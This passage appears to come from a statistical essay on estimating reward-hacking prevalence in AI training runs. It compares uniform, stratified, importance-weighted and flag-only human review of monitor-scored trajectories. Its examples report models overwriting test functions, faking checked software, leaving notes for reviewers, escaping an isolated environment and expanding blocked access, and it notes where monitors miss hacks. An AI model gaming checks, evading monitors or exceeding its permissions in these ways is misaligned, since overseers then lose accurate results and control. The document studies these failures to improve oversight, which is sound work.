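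With m = 20 trajectories per environment and a correlation of ρ = 0.1 between the verdicts on them, the design effect is 2.9, so 1,000 reviews give about the same precision as 345 independent ones. At a prevalence of 1%, the standard error rises from 0.315 to 0.54 percentage points.

At this prevalence, a correlation of 0.1 means the environments' hack rates have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around an average of 1%. Most environments would have almost no hacks and a few would have many. If one environment in twenty has a weak checker, a random draw of 50 environments has an 8% chance of including none with a weak checker, and the review would then miss most of the hacking in the run.

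Spreading the reviews out reduces the loss. Five trajectories from each of 200 environments are worth about 714 independent reviews. The best number per environment depends on how long a new task takes to learn:

m = √( (time to learn a task / time to read a trajectory) × (1 − ρ)/ρ )

If learning a task takes an hour and reading a trajectory takes ten minutes, the best m is about 7 trajectories per environment. In 10,000 minutes, reviewers can then complete about 540 reviews, which are as informative as about 336 independent ones. If they read 20 trajectories per environment instead, they can complete about 770 reviews in the same time, but these are only as informative as 265 independent ones.

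This penalty does not apply to a uniform draw from the whole run, even if hacks are just as concentrated, because the draw picks each trajectory's environment independently of the others.

### Training step as a stratum

Hacking can also cluster in time. In one experiment, researchers trained the open model Qwen3-4B on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. The prompt mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution, and the environment let the model overwrite that function. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. In every run without countermeasures, it began exploiting this loophole within about 80 to 100 of the 200 training steps. After training, it hacked 79% of the time on a separate set of evaluation problems.

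The average hack rate over such a run doesn't describe any part of it. Suppose, for simplicity, that 0.1% of trajectories are hacks during the first 90 steps and 79% during the last 110. Prevalence over the whole run is then 43%, which is far from the rate at any step. A team that read only trajectories from the first 50 steps would probably conclude that the environment was sound.

Proportional allocation works well here, unlike in the example run. A uniform sample of 1,000 would have a standard error of 1.57 points, and dividing the same reviews proportionally between the two phases would reduce it to 0.96. Proportional allocation removes the variance between phases, which is a large part of the total here because their hack rates differ so much.

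Developers can't easily predict when the change will come. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on LeetCode problems, most with this loophole, and noted the first step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks. This onset varied with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem. It also varied between repeated runs with identical settings, and a higher hacking rate before training didn't reliably lead to an earlier onset. When they used five runs of a training recipe to predict the median onset in five more runs of the same recipe, the average error was 24%.

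This uncertainty matters less for a review that starts after the run ends, because the developer only has to sample from the whole of training. To limit the number of strata in the example run, the developer could split only the weak-checker group into four equal phases of training and leave the other two groups whole. That makes six strata, and Neyman's 309 weak-checker reviews would provide about 77 per phase. A rise in the hack rate from 5% to 30% would be obvious at that sample size, but a rise from 14% to 18% would not.

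### Ranking environments is a different task

Engineers often want to know which environments to repair first, but a sample designed to estimate overall prevalence is poorly suited to ranking them. Such a sample needs few reviews from an environment with few trajectories, because that environment hardly affects the total, but ranking requires about as many reviews from it as from a large one.

Reliable rankings also take far more reading. Suppose hacks make up 10% of trajectories in one environment and 25% in another, and reviewers read 20 from each. About one time in seven, they will find no more hacks in the worse environment than in the better one. The environments ranked worst are also likely to look worse than they are. If 50 environments all had a true rate of 5% and reviewers read 20 trajectories from each, there would be a 98% chance that at least one had an observed rate of 15% or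 more. A developer who uses the reviews to pick the worst environments should draw a fresh sample from them before reporting their rates.

Even the true hack rates may not give the best order for repairs. Deng and colleagues also estimated how strongly a reinforced hack on one problem raised hacking on the others. In an environment where the model could see some of the tests, most solutions that passed only those tests were ordinary mistakes. Answers written specifically to match the tests were much rarer, but they eventually dominated training.

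## Position three: let the monitor's score set the chance of being drawn

The third position uses the monitor's suspicion score to set each trajectory's chance of being drawn for human review. Trajectories with the same environment and reward can differ greatly in what the agent did. The monitor reads the trajectory, so its score can separate hacks from honest work more sharply than environment and reward can. In the example run, the hack rate is 16% in the riskiest group by environment and reward, and 35% in the high score band.

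Statisticians call this importance sampling. The developer deliberately draws some trajectories more often than others, then weights the results to correct for the unequal chances. YouTube and Pinterest measure rule-breaking content this way. EleutherAI uses importance sampling for a different problem, estimating how likely a model is to hack rather than how often it hacked in logged trajectories. It draws openings for the model's reasoning that steer it toward exploits, then reweights the results.

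### Draw unevenly, then weight

In a run of N trajectories, the developer first gives each trajectory i a probability q_i of being picked at any one draw. These probabilities add up to 1, and every one of them must be above zero. The developer then makes n draws, and the reviewers judge each trajectory drawn. Each hack counts in inverse proportion to its probability. With Y again 1 for a hack and 0 for an honest trajectory, the estimate is

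p̂ = (1/n) × Σ Y_i / (N × q_i)

where the sum runs over the draws. Under uniform sampling q_i is 1/N, every hack counts as 1, and the estimate is the familiar x/n. In general a hack counts as 1/(N × q_i), its relative weight, which is below 1 for trajectories that the design favours and above 1 for those it draws less often.

Strief and Meeden, in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, interpret a weight more intuitively as the number of population units that one sampled unit represents. The table applies this interpretation to the example run, using the square-root rule explained below.

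| Score band | Reviews | Trajectories represented by each review | Expected hacks found | Hacks represented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 217 | 184 | 76.0 | 14,000 |
| Middle | 232 | 689 | 5.8 | 4,000 |
| Low | 551 | 3,269 | 0.6 | 2,000 |
| All | 1,000 | | 82.4 | 20,000 |

Suppose the reviewers find 76, 6 and 1 hacks in the three bands. The weighted count is 76 × 184 + 6 × 689 + 1 × 3,269, or about 21,400 hacks, for an estimated prevalence of 1.07%. If the developer forgot the weights and divided 83 hacks by 1,000 reviews, the result would be 8.3%, about eight times the true prevalence.

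### A poor monitor doesn't bias the estimate

The proof takes one line. A single draw picks trajectory i with probability q_i and then contributes Y_i / (N × q_i), so its average contribution, summed over the whole run, is

Σ q_i × Y_i / (N × q_i) = Σ Y_i / N = p

The average of n such draws also has expected value p. The probabilities cancel, so the estimate is unbiased even if the scores have nothing to do with hacking.

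A poor monitor instead makes the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues simulated this with an artificial population of 300,000 items, 0.5% of which were violations. They drew 500 samples of 10,000 items each, then repeated this with scores that separated violations from other content less well. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true prevalence, in relative terms. The 95% interval widened by 27% when they degraded the scores moderately and by 63% when they degraded them severely.

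The proof fails if some hacks can't be selected. A developer who never draws from the low score band of the example run will get 0.90% on average, because the 2,000 hacks there can never enter the sum. The proof also fails if the weights don't match the probabilities used in the draw. A language model may score the same trajectory differently the second time, so the developer has to save the original scores. Pinterest stores the weights and the model versions with each day's sample.

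### The square-root rule

Unbiasedness leaves the developer free to choose the probabilities that give the smallest standard error. The variance of the estimate is

variance = (1/n) × [ Σ Y_i / (N² × q_i) − p² ]

where the sum now runs over the whole run. A developer who already knew the verdicts could draw only hacks, each with the same probability. Every draw would then contribute exactly p, and the variance would be zero, but there would be nothing left to estimate.

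Liu, in the account of YouTube's design, replaces the unknown verdict with g_i, the violation rate expected among items with the same score. The best probabilities minimise Σ g_i / q_i while adding up to 1. Raising q_i slightly lowers this sum at the rate g_i / q_i². If that rate were higher for one trajectory than for another, moving some probability to the first would reduce the variance. At the minimum the rate is therefore the same everywhere:

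g_i / q_i² = constant, so q_i ∝ √g_i

A trajectory in the high band of the example run is 315 times as likely to be a hack as one in the low band, so the rule draws it about 18 times as often. This produces the 217, 232 and 551 reviews in the table, with a standard error of 0.169 percentage points. A uniform sample would need about 3,450 reviews to reach the same standard error. The best allocation by environment and reward gave a standard error of 0.188 points and about 51 hacks, compared with 82 hacks under this rule.

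The developer doesn't need exact rates. If the guess for the low band is off by a factor of four in either direction, the standard error rises only to 0.180 points.

If the developer treats the three score bands as strata and divides the reviews by Neyman allocation, the standard error in the example run is 0.164 points, slightly lower than the 0.169 from importance sampling. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020), a paper on evaluating classifiers when one class is very rare, by contrast describes stratified sampling as less effective than importance sampling at reducing variance. Importance sampling has the advantage when scores are informative within a band, because it can give every trajectory its own probability.

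### From a suspicion score to a hack rate

The rule needs the hack rate at each score, and a monitor's scores may not be close to those rates. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), a study of language-model monitors, describes its 0-to-1 suspicion scores as uncalibrated, and the scores in *SWE-Marathon* measure severity. In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a dataset of exploitable environments and recorded hacks, a GPT-5.4 judge that saw the agent's full reasoning gave hacks an average score of 0.96 and legitimate trajectories an average of 0.18. With the same averages, a training run in which 1% of trajectories were hacks would have a mean score of about 0.19, so a developer who read the scores as probabilities would expect about 19% of the trajectories to be hacks.

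Liu found the same problem with YouTube's classifiers. Engineers often train a classifier on a mixture with far more violations than the real population, and its scores reflect that mixture. To correct for this, an analyst can use earlier reviews to estimate the violation rates, either by grouping the scores into a few bands and computing the rate in each, or by fitting a smooth curve such as a logistic regression. The curve extrapolates from violations at high scores to low scores, where past samples may contain none, so its low-score estimates depend heavily on the assumed shape. If the earlier reviews came from a weighted sample, either method needs the weights too.

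Past rates also go out of date. YouTube uploaders may learn to make violations that the classifier scores lower, and Liu suggests using only recent data or giving old data less weight. An agent also changes during training, so a score of 0.3 may correspond to different hack rates early and late in a run. Outdated rates make the design less efficient but, by the proof above, don't bias it.

### Drawing in proportion to the score

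A developer with calibrated scores might skip the square root and draw trajectories in direct proportion to their scores, so that one ten times as likely to be a hack is drawn ten times as often. In the example run, this gives 700 reviews to the high band, 200 to the middle and 100 to the low. The reviewers would find about 250 hacks, 25 times as many as in a uniform sample, but the standard error would be 0.315 points, exactly the same as under uniform sampling.

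None of the works cited here gives this result, so we derive it here. Suppose that every score s_i is calibrated and above zero, and that the developer draws in proportion to s_i^γ, where γ sets how strongly the design favours high scores. Then

q_i = s_i^γ / (N × mean(s^γ))

Putting this into the variance formula turns the sum into mean(s^γ) × mean(Y × s^−γ). Calibration means that the average of Y among trajectories with score s is s, so the second mean equals mean(s^(1−γ)). The variance of one draw is therefore

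mean(s^γ) × mean(s^(1−γ)) − p²

The variance is the same at γ and 1 − γ. With γ = 0, which is uniform sampling, the first mean is 1 and the second is p, so the variance is p(1 − p). With γ = 1 the two means swap values, which leaves their product unchanged. The variance is lowest at γ = ½, which is the square-root rule, and above γ = 1 it is higher than under uniform sampling. In the example run, drawing in proportion to the square of the score (γ = 2) would give a standard error of about 4.5 points.

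The many hacks in the sample add little precision because low-band hacks rarely appear but carry a large weight when they do. With 100 reviews in the low band, 89% of samples will contain no low-band hack, and their estimates will centre on about 0.90%. In the remaining 11%, a single low-band hack has a relative weight of 9 and adds 0.90 percentage points, which roughly doubles the estimate. The extra hacks from the high band help engineers, but they mainly add precision to a part of the total that the developer could already estimate well.

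The condition that every score is above zero matters because, if the monitor could identify some trajectories as certainly honest, the design could skip them and would beat uniform sampling. But a developer can't verify that those trajectories are honest without reading them.

### Defensive mixtures

Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, warns that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. In a log of finite length the variance can't be infinite, but it can be enormous if some hacks have scores near zero. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposes a simple protection, which is to make a share λ of the draws from the original population:

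q_i = λ × (1/N) + (1 − λ) × (score-based probability)

Each q_i is now at least λ/N, so no relative weight can exceed 1/λ, which is 5 when λ = 0.2. Hesterberg generally uses values of λ from 0.1 to 0.5, the range Liu suggests for YouTube, with larger values when the score-based design is doubtful or the sample will be used to answer many questions. Hesterberg also reports that results aren't very sensitive to the choice unless λ is close to zero.

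In the example run, the developer could draw 200 trajectories uniformly and 800 in proportion to the score, then use the mixed probability to weight every hack, whichever part of the sample it came from. Mixing in the uniform draws lowers the standard error of the score-proportional design from 0.315 to 0.213 points. The table compares the designs, and its last column adds a case where the monitor misses a new exploit in 10,000 further trajectories, all of which score in the low band.

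| Design | Reviews (high / middle / low) | Expected hacks found | Points added by one low-band hack | Standard error (points) | Standard error with the new exploit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 20 / 80 / 900 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.315 | 0.384 |
| Square root | 217 / 232 / 551 | 82 | 0.16 | 0.169 | 0.330 |
| Proportional to score | 700 / 200 / 100 | 250 | 0.90 | 0.315 | 0.740 |
| Proportional to score, 20% uniform | 564 / 176 / 260 | 202 | 0.35 | 0.213 | 0.466 |

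All four designs would still give unbiased estimates of the new true prevalence, 1.5%. The square-root design still beats uniform sampling, even though the monitor misses a third of all hacks, because it sends more than half of the reviews to the low band. The mixture does better than the score-proportional design but still worse than uniform sampling.

Adding the same 20% to the square-root design raises the standard error in the original example run only slightly, from 0.169 to 0.171 points. With three broad bands, the addition also helps little, because the largest relative weight is already only 1.6. It becomes useful when every trajectory has its own score and some scores are tiny.

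### What to divide by

The estimate used so far carries the names of Hansen and Hurwitz, who published it in 1943 for sampling with replacement. The same trajectory can come up twice, and its verdict then counts twice. Horvitz and Thompson extended the method in 1952 to sampling without replacement, as Henderson (2006) recounts. Their estimator weights each distinct trajectory by the inverse of π_i, the chance that it enters the sample at all:

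p̂ = (1/N) × Σ Y_i / π_i

Penn State's course notes *Unequal Probability Sampling* explain that the Horvitz-Thompson estimator works with or without replacement and that both estimators are unbiased. The usual unbiased estimate of the Horvitz-Thompson variance also requires the probability that each pair of trajectories is sampled together, which Strief and Meeden note can be impossible to compute.

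Whether the draw is with or without replacement hardly matters for a thousand reviews out of two million trajectories. Liu approximates the expected number of repeats in n draws with replacement as (n²/2) × Σ q_i². Under the square-root rule in the example run, this is about 0.8 repeats, so a developer can draw without replacement and still use the simpler with-replacement formula. The difference would matter more at YouTube if prevalence counted views, because a few very popular videos would then make up much of the draw.

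A third estimator divides the weighted number of hacks by the sum of the weights of everything reviewed, instead of by a total known from the log. Statisticians call it the ratio or Hájek estimator:

p̂ = Σ (Y_i / q_i) / Σ (1 / q_i)

The ratio estimate, which makes the weights add up to 100%, has a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows. For rare events, it is usually worse than an estimate that uses the known total, because the honest trajectories now affect the result through the denominator and their weights vary from sample to sample. In one of Hesterberg's simulations, which estimated a probability of 1% from 40 draws, importance sampling with the known total cut the mean squared error from 2.475 to 0.068 squared percentage points. On the same draws, the ratio estimate had an error of 4.14, worse than without importance sampling. Adding a 10% defensive mixture reduced the ratio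 estimate's error to 0.240.

In the example run, the ratio estimate has a slightly larger standard error under the square-root rule, 0.175 points compared with 0.169. A developer needs the ratio estimate mainly when the total isn't in the log. For instance, to estimate the hack rate among trajectories in which the agent searched the disk, the developer may have to estimate the number of such trajectories from the sample too.

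Post-stratification is a better refinement when the probabilities depend only on the score band. If the developer draws at random from the whole run, the number of reviews in each band varies around its expected value, but the Hansen-Hurwitz estimate in effect divides the hacks found in each band by the expected number. Liu recommends dividing by the actual number, then combining the results by weighting each band's rate by the band's known size. In the example run, this lowers the standard error from 0.169 to 0.165 points.

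Using the actual counts helps more when reviews are missing. Suppose the reviewers start with the highest scores and have read only half of the low-band sample when the developer needs an estimate. Dividing the weighted hacks by the 725 or so finished reviews gives 1.31% on average, which is too high because the unread trajectories are the least likely to contain hacks. Dividing by the planned 1,000 gives 0.95%, which is too low because half of the low-band hacks are missing from the total. Post-stratification gives 1.00%, provided that finished and unfinished trajectories in the same band have the same hack rate. It can't correct the estimate if reviewers set aside the hardest cases within a band.

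Post-stratification doesn't solve the shortage of hacks in the low band. Under the square-root rule, about 54% of samples would contain no hacks from that band, and for those samples the reported standard error would be too small, as in the stratified design.

### Pinterest's daily sample

Dobi and colleagues describe a working system that applies these ideas every day. Pinterest wants to know what share of views went to violating content, so the sampling weight of item j combines its number of views C_j with a risk score s_j from a safety model:

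w_j = C_j^ν × (s_j^γ + ε)

The exponent ν controls how strongly the design favours widely seen items, and γ controls how strongly it favours risky ones. The floor ε keeps every probability above zero, and items without a score get the day's median score. Production uses ν = 1 and γ = 1. In a training run where every trajectory counts once, the developer would drop C_j, leaving s^γ + ε.

A very small floor makes the estimate unbiased but still allows very large weights. Pinterest's simulation used a floor of one millionth, with scores averaging about 0.2, so an item that scored zero would have a relative weight of about 200,000. With γ = 1, a floor of a quarter of the average score gives the same design as a defensive mixture with λ = 0.2, and caps the relative weight at 5.

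To draw the sample, Pinterest uses weighted reservoir sampling, which passes through the log once and never has to hold all of it in memory. For each item, the program picks a random number U between 0 and 1 and computes a key:

key = −log(U) / w

The program keeps the m items with the smallest keys. An item with four times the weight of another has a key that is on average a quarter as large, so it is more likely to stay in the sample. The program also saves the largest key it kept, τ, because the chance of including an item with weight w is roughly 1 − exp(−w × τ). During a training run, a developer could use this method to keep the sample current as new trajectories arrive, but changing the monitor partway through would require rescoring the earlier ones.

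Dobi and colleagues set the exponents by trial:

1. The team decides how small a change in prevalence it needs to detect and works back to the width of interval this requires.
2. It starts with ν = 1, a small floor, and γ at 0 or 1.
3. It runs both versions for a few days and records the number of violations found, the width of the interval and the effective sample size.
4. It raises γ to find more violations, as long as the effective sample size stays above a minimum, and stops at the smallest γ that finds enough.

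The effective sample size, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced, measures how uneven the weights are. If a_i is the weight of each reviewed item, violating or not, then

effective sample size = (Σ a_i)² / Σ a_i²

When all the weights are equal, the effective sample size equals the actual sample size. In the example run, 1,000 reviews have an effective sample size of about 666 under the square-root rule and 123 under the score-proportional design.

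This is a good guide for questions unrelated to the score. If agents searched the disk in 30% of trajectories regardless of suspicion score, the standard error of that figure would be about 1.4 percentage points under uniform sampling, 1.8 under the square-root rule and 4.1 under the score-proportional design. The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* regards this as a major obstacle for surveys with several purposes, because probabilities that suit one variable may suit others badly.

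The effective sample size is a poor guide to the precision of the estimated hack rate. Putting 666 into the formula for a uniform sample gives a standard error of 0.386 points, more than twice the true 0.169, because the formula ignores where the hacks are. In Pinterest's simulations, raising γ from 0 to 1 cut the effective sample size to 43% of the actual one but made the interval 46% narrower. When the scores got worse, the interval widened although the effective sample size hardly changed. Requiring a minimum effective sample size can therefore rule out a design that would have estimated prevalence better. For a developer who has rough hack rates for each band, the variance formula is a better way to compare designs.

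### Why Pinterest uses an exponent of 1

By the derivation above, γ = 1 should give no gain in precision over γ = 0 if the scores are calibrated. Pinterest's simulation can produce a 46% narrower interval because its scores aren't calibrated. The score distributions that Dobi and colleagues published for it imply that an item scored 0.5 has a 0.5% chance of being a violation, while one scored 0.8 has a 72% chance. At low scores, the violation rate rises roughly as the 4.5th power of the score, so its square root rises as about the 2.25th power. An exponent of 1 on the raw score therefore favours high scores less strongly than the square-root rule does in that range.

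The results of the simulation mostly agree with this:

| Exponent γ | Violations in the sample | Width of the 95% interval | Effective share of the sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5% | 46% narrower once γ reaches 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.9% | baseline | 43% |
| 2 | not reported | about 15% narrower than baseline | 8% |
| 4 | 20% | 2.9 times the baseline | about 1% |

The failure at γ = 4 seems to come mainly from the ratio estimator. At that exponent, harmless items with low scores get very large weights, which make the denominator erratic. The published settings suggest that an estimate using the known total number of views would have had an interval roughly half as wide as the baseline's. Pinterest's caution makes sense for the estimator it uses, but a developer who knows the number of trajectories in a run can favour high scores more strongly, up to the square-root rule.

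The right exponent depends on whether the developer has converted the monitor's scores into hack rates. If so, the exponent should be ½. If not, the developer can't tell in advance whether an exponent of 1 is too weak or too strong, and would do better to calibrate the scores first, even with only three rough bands.

In production at Pinterest, the score-weighted design raised the share of violations in the samples by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with weighting by views alone. These factors don't show how much precision improved, as the 250 hacks in the score-proportional design illustrate. For YouTube, Liu reports that importance sampling with post-stratification more than tripled the number of violations in the sample and narrowed the interval by more than 30%, about as much as doubling the number of reviews would.

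Pinterest also has much larger samples than human reviewers could read. A language model labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day in each of those policy areas, and people check a subsample. When the estimate jumps, the team relabels the same items and sends the violations that affect the result most to experts before accepting the change. A developer with a thousand human reviews has even more reason to get a second opinion on any hack found in a trajectory with a low score. Under the square-root rule in the example run, one mistaken verdict in the low band shifts the estimate as much as 18 mistaken verdicts in the high band would.

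## Position four: read only what the monitor flags

In the designs so far, every trajectory has some chance of reaching a reviewer. Under the fourth position, reviewers read only the trajectories that the monitor scores above some threshold. In the example run, these are the 40,000 trajectories in the high score band.

### More exploits per hour of reading

If the developer draws 1,000 trajectories at random from the high band, reviewers will find about 350 hacks, compared with 10 in a uniform sample. At ten minutes per trajectory, they find a hack about every half hour instead of every 17 hours.

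The advantage is just as large for rare exploits. Suppose one exploit accounts for 1% of the hacks in the high band, or 140 trajectories in the whole run. Reviewers who read 1,000 flagged trajectories have a 97% chance of seeing it at least once. With a uniform sample of the same size, the chance is 7%.

Engineers can repair an environment without knowing how common an exploit is. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested a way to automate these repairs. One agent looks for a way to cheat a checker, a second patches the checker, and the first then attacks the patched version. Before this loop starts, the program moves the checker out of the agent's workspace. On 102 terminal tasks, Claude Opus 5 initially succeeded in 69.9% of its attempts when told to cheat. Moving the checker reduced this to 30.1%, and the loop then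 reduced it to 12.1%. The share of honest attempts that passed fell only from 93.1% to 91.2%.

The same experiment suggests that reviewers should work in rounds. When the program collected up to 15 exploits per task and then patched the checker once, Opus 5 still succeeded 24.5% of the time. Many tasks have several exploits, and fixing one can leave the others open. In one task that required a working virtual display, agents passed by installing empty packages with the right names, running a dummy process that looked like the display server, or replacing the program that reports screen resolutions.

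The 350 hacks in the high band may also be copies of a few exploits. If reviewers group the flagged trajectories by environment and apparent method, they can read a few from each group and spend the saved time on less familiar trajectories. This makes the review more useful to engineers, but the share of hacks in this sample no longer estimates the share in the band.

Monitors can also flag problems during training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Staff changed the environments and went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned the behaviour. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring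 after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI's monitor took 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment in September. A person began reviewing the case three minutes later. A sample drawn after the run would have come too late and would probably have missed the incident.

### What people read at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI uses a monitor's flags to choose which of its employees' coding-agent conversations people read. It said in March 2026 that it monitored 99.9% of internal coding traffic, using GPT-5.4 Thinking to read the agents' reasoning and tool calls. That figure doesn't measure how much misbehaviour the monitor recognises. Over about five months and tens of millions of trajectories, OpenAI escalated about 1,000 conversations to people, or roughly 50 a week. That is at most one trajectory in 10,000, though the rate depends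 on how serious a case must look before OpenAI escalates it.

Those agents were doing ordinary work, and OpenAI's monitoring of training was less complete. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, acknowledges that earlier monitoring didn't cover every training run that used tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning that uses tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are paged for the most serious alerts and are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also reported monitoring all internal deployments that use tools.

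NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the layers of this system as of October. Classifiers first screen the model's internal activity, a language model reviews what they flag, and an investigating agent examines the cases that still look suspicious. A random 5% of the activity the classifiers don't flag also goes on for further review, as a check on what they miss. Frontier reinforcement-learning runs skip the classifiers and go straight to the language model. The random 5% doesn't give people a random sample to review, and it won't reveal an exploit that both the classifiers and the language model miss.

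According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company checks environments for possible hacks before training and monitors trajectories during training. For Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 summarised the trajectories for researchers and rated each one for surprising or concerning behaviour. Besides the network workarounds described earlier, the summarising tool flagged about 0.2% of training episodes because the model expanded its access after being blocked, for example by reaching a command line from a restricted graphical interface.

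Anthropic also monitored the model's internal features, which are patterns of activity associated with concepts such as deception or reward hacking. Researchers periodically sampled training transcripts and flagged those in which a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. An automated pipeline grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups with innocent explanations, such as a model writing fiction about deception. People then read the most concerning groups. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for scoring files, which it eventually found.

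With a threshold of this kind, each feature will flag about 1% of the training transcripts if they resemble the reference set, regardless of how many contain hacks. The number of flags is therefore useful for planning reviewers' workload, but not for estimating how common hacks are.

Anthropic tested its training monitor on a varied set of known reward hacks. The monitor flagged about 90% of them often enough that they would have counted as a severe issue if they had appeared in training. The misses included a model doing only the part of a task that would be graded, and one stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. The 90% refers to the hacks in the test set, not to the share of hacked trajectories the monitor would flag in a real run. A monitor can alert engineers to an exploit by flagging only some of the trajectories that use it, but a count of hacks based on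 those flags would leave out the rest.

Each further filter can also lose cases. Anthropic monitors employees' use of its models with a separate system that doesn't cover reinforcement learning. One of the system's monitors flags about 1% of the traffic it reads, and a second stage removes 95% of those flags. A summarising tool then brings about 30 cases a week to a researcher. In two incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but neither reached a researcher through this system, probably because the second stage focused on other kinds of risk.

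Human review can also become the bottleneck. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and people had to judge every environment that the automated review flagged. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of these environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configuration, and it reinstated the flagged ones only after repair. Even so, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer. At the end of August, after security incidents prompted a wider pause, some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review.

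Neither company relies entirely on flags. Anthropic reports that its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from key settings, including the monitoring of reinforcement learning. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts by random sampling, text searches or other methods that didn't depend on a model's score, and found few important misses. Readers can't calculate an upper limit on missed hacks from this without the number of random draws and the verdicts on them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's September guidelines recommend manual review alongside agents when cleaning training data.

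### A precise floor

Suppose the reviewers draw 1,000 of the 40,000 flagged trajectories at random and find 350 hacks. The flagged trajectories make up 2% of the run, so the estimated share of all trajectories that are flagged hacks is

0.02 × 0.35 = 0.70%

Its standard error is

0.02 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 1,000) = 0.030 percentage points

The developer could report a prevalence of 0.70% plus or minus 0.06 percentage points, an interval about a tenth as wide as the one from uniform sampling. The true prevalence is 1.00%, ten standard errors above that estimate. The interval is correct for hacks in the high band, but it leaves out the 6,000 hacks elsewhere, which are 30% of the total. Weighting can't correct for this because no trajectories outside the high band are read.

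If the human verdicts are right, the result still lets the developer claim with 95% confidence that at least 0.65% of trajectories, or about 13,000, are hacks. That may be enough to justify stopping a run. But the result can't show that a run is clean, since it would also fit a prevalence of 1% or 5%. METR similarly warned that the examples it found by searching don't provide a base rate.

Even the lower bound depends on sampling the flagged trajectories at random. Reviewers tend to start with the highest-scoring trajectories, and might find 900 hacks in the first 1,000. Applying that 90% rate to all 40,000 flagged trajectories would give 36,000 hacks, almost twice the number in the entire run. Without random sampling, the reviewers can claim only the 900 hacks they found, or 0.045% of the run.

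In the example run, the flagged-only estimate of overall prevalence has a typical total error of about 0.30 points, slightly less than the 0.315 points for uniform sampling. But the flagged-only interval leaves out nearly all of that error, whereas the uniform sample's interval reflects its own. If the agent also used the new exploit from the previous section, prevalence would rise to 1.50% but the flagged-only estimate would not change.

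Trends in flagged hacks can mislead in the same way. Suppose engineers patch the exploits the monitor detects, and in the next run flagged hacks fall from 14,000 to 7,000 while unflagged ones rise from 6,000 to 13,000. The flagged-only figure halves to 0.35%, although prevalence is still 1.00%. A fall in flagged hacks is good evidence of less hacking only if the monitor still catches about the same share of hacks.

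### Checking the flags doesn't measure the misses

Zeng and colleagues also audited 1,860 terminal tasks from five collections, and their checks show how a team can have good evidence about false alarms and none about misses. They told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to look for shortcuts that would pass the checker without solving the task. The agents couldn't see the checker's code. A language model then judged the 4,848 trajectories that passed and marked 3,632 of them (75%) as hacks. These came from 409 tasks, or 22% of those audited.

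People checked the first 49 environments in which the judge had confirmed a hack and found no false positives. If those 49 were a random sample of the 409, the rule of three would put the share of false positives among the 409 below about 6%. The first 49 may differ from the rest, but the check is still reasonable evidence that the hacks the judge confirmed are real.

Zeng and colleagues discarded the 1,216 passing trajectories that the judge labeled legitimate, and they report no such check of them. The judge caught about 97% of the hacks among passing trajectories if a tenth of the discarded ones were hacks, but 86% if half were. The hand check of the flagged environments would have given the same result in either case. Checking a few hundred randomly chosen discarded trajectories would easily have distinguished the two cases.

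The low number of false alarms may not carry over to training either. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of honest trajectories would produce about 12 false alarms among the 3,632 flags in the audit, where most passing trajectories were hacks. In the example run, it would produce 19,800, so about half of all flags would be wrong even if the judge caught every hack.

Because the agents had instructions to cheat, neither the 75% nor the 22% estimates how often agents hack in ordinary training. Stronger agents or more attempts might find exploits in some of the other 1,451 tasks, so the 22% is closer to a lower bound on the share of tasks that an agent can hack, which is valuable information for repairing checkers.

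### Adding random reviews from the rest

A common compromise is to spend most of the budget on flagged trajectories and the remainder on random draws from everything else. Suppose the developer of the example run reads 800 flagged trajectories and 200 unflagged ones. Weighting the two groups by their sizes gives an unbiased estimate:

p̂ = 0.02 × (hacks in flagged sample / 800) + 0.98 × (hacks in unflagged sample / 200)

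The reviewers find about 281 hacks, but the standard error is 0.384 percentage points, worse than the 0.315 of a uniform sample that finds ten. The unflagged group contributes 99% of the variance. Its 200 reviews have a 54% chance of containing no hack, which would leave the estimate close to 0.70%. A single hack among them raises the estimate by 0.49 points, to about 1.19%.

The table shows how the standard error changes as reviews move from the flagged group to the rest.

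| Flagged reviews | Random reviews from the rest | Expected hacks found | Standard error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0 | 350 | no unbiased estimate |
| 900 | 100 | 315 | 0.542 |
| 800 | 200 | 281 | 0.384 |
| 700 | 300 | 246 | 0.315 |
| 500 | 500 | 177 | 0.246 |
| 150 | 850 | 55 | 0.201 |

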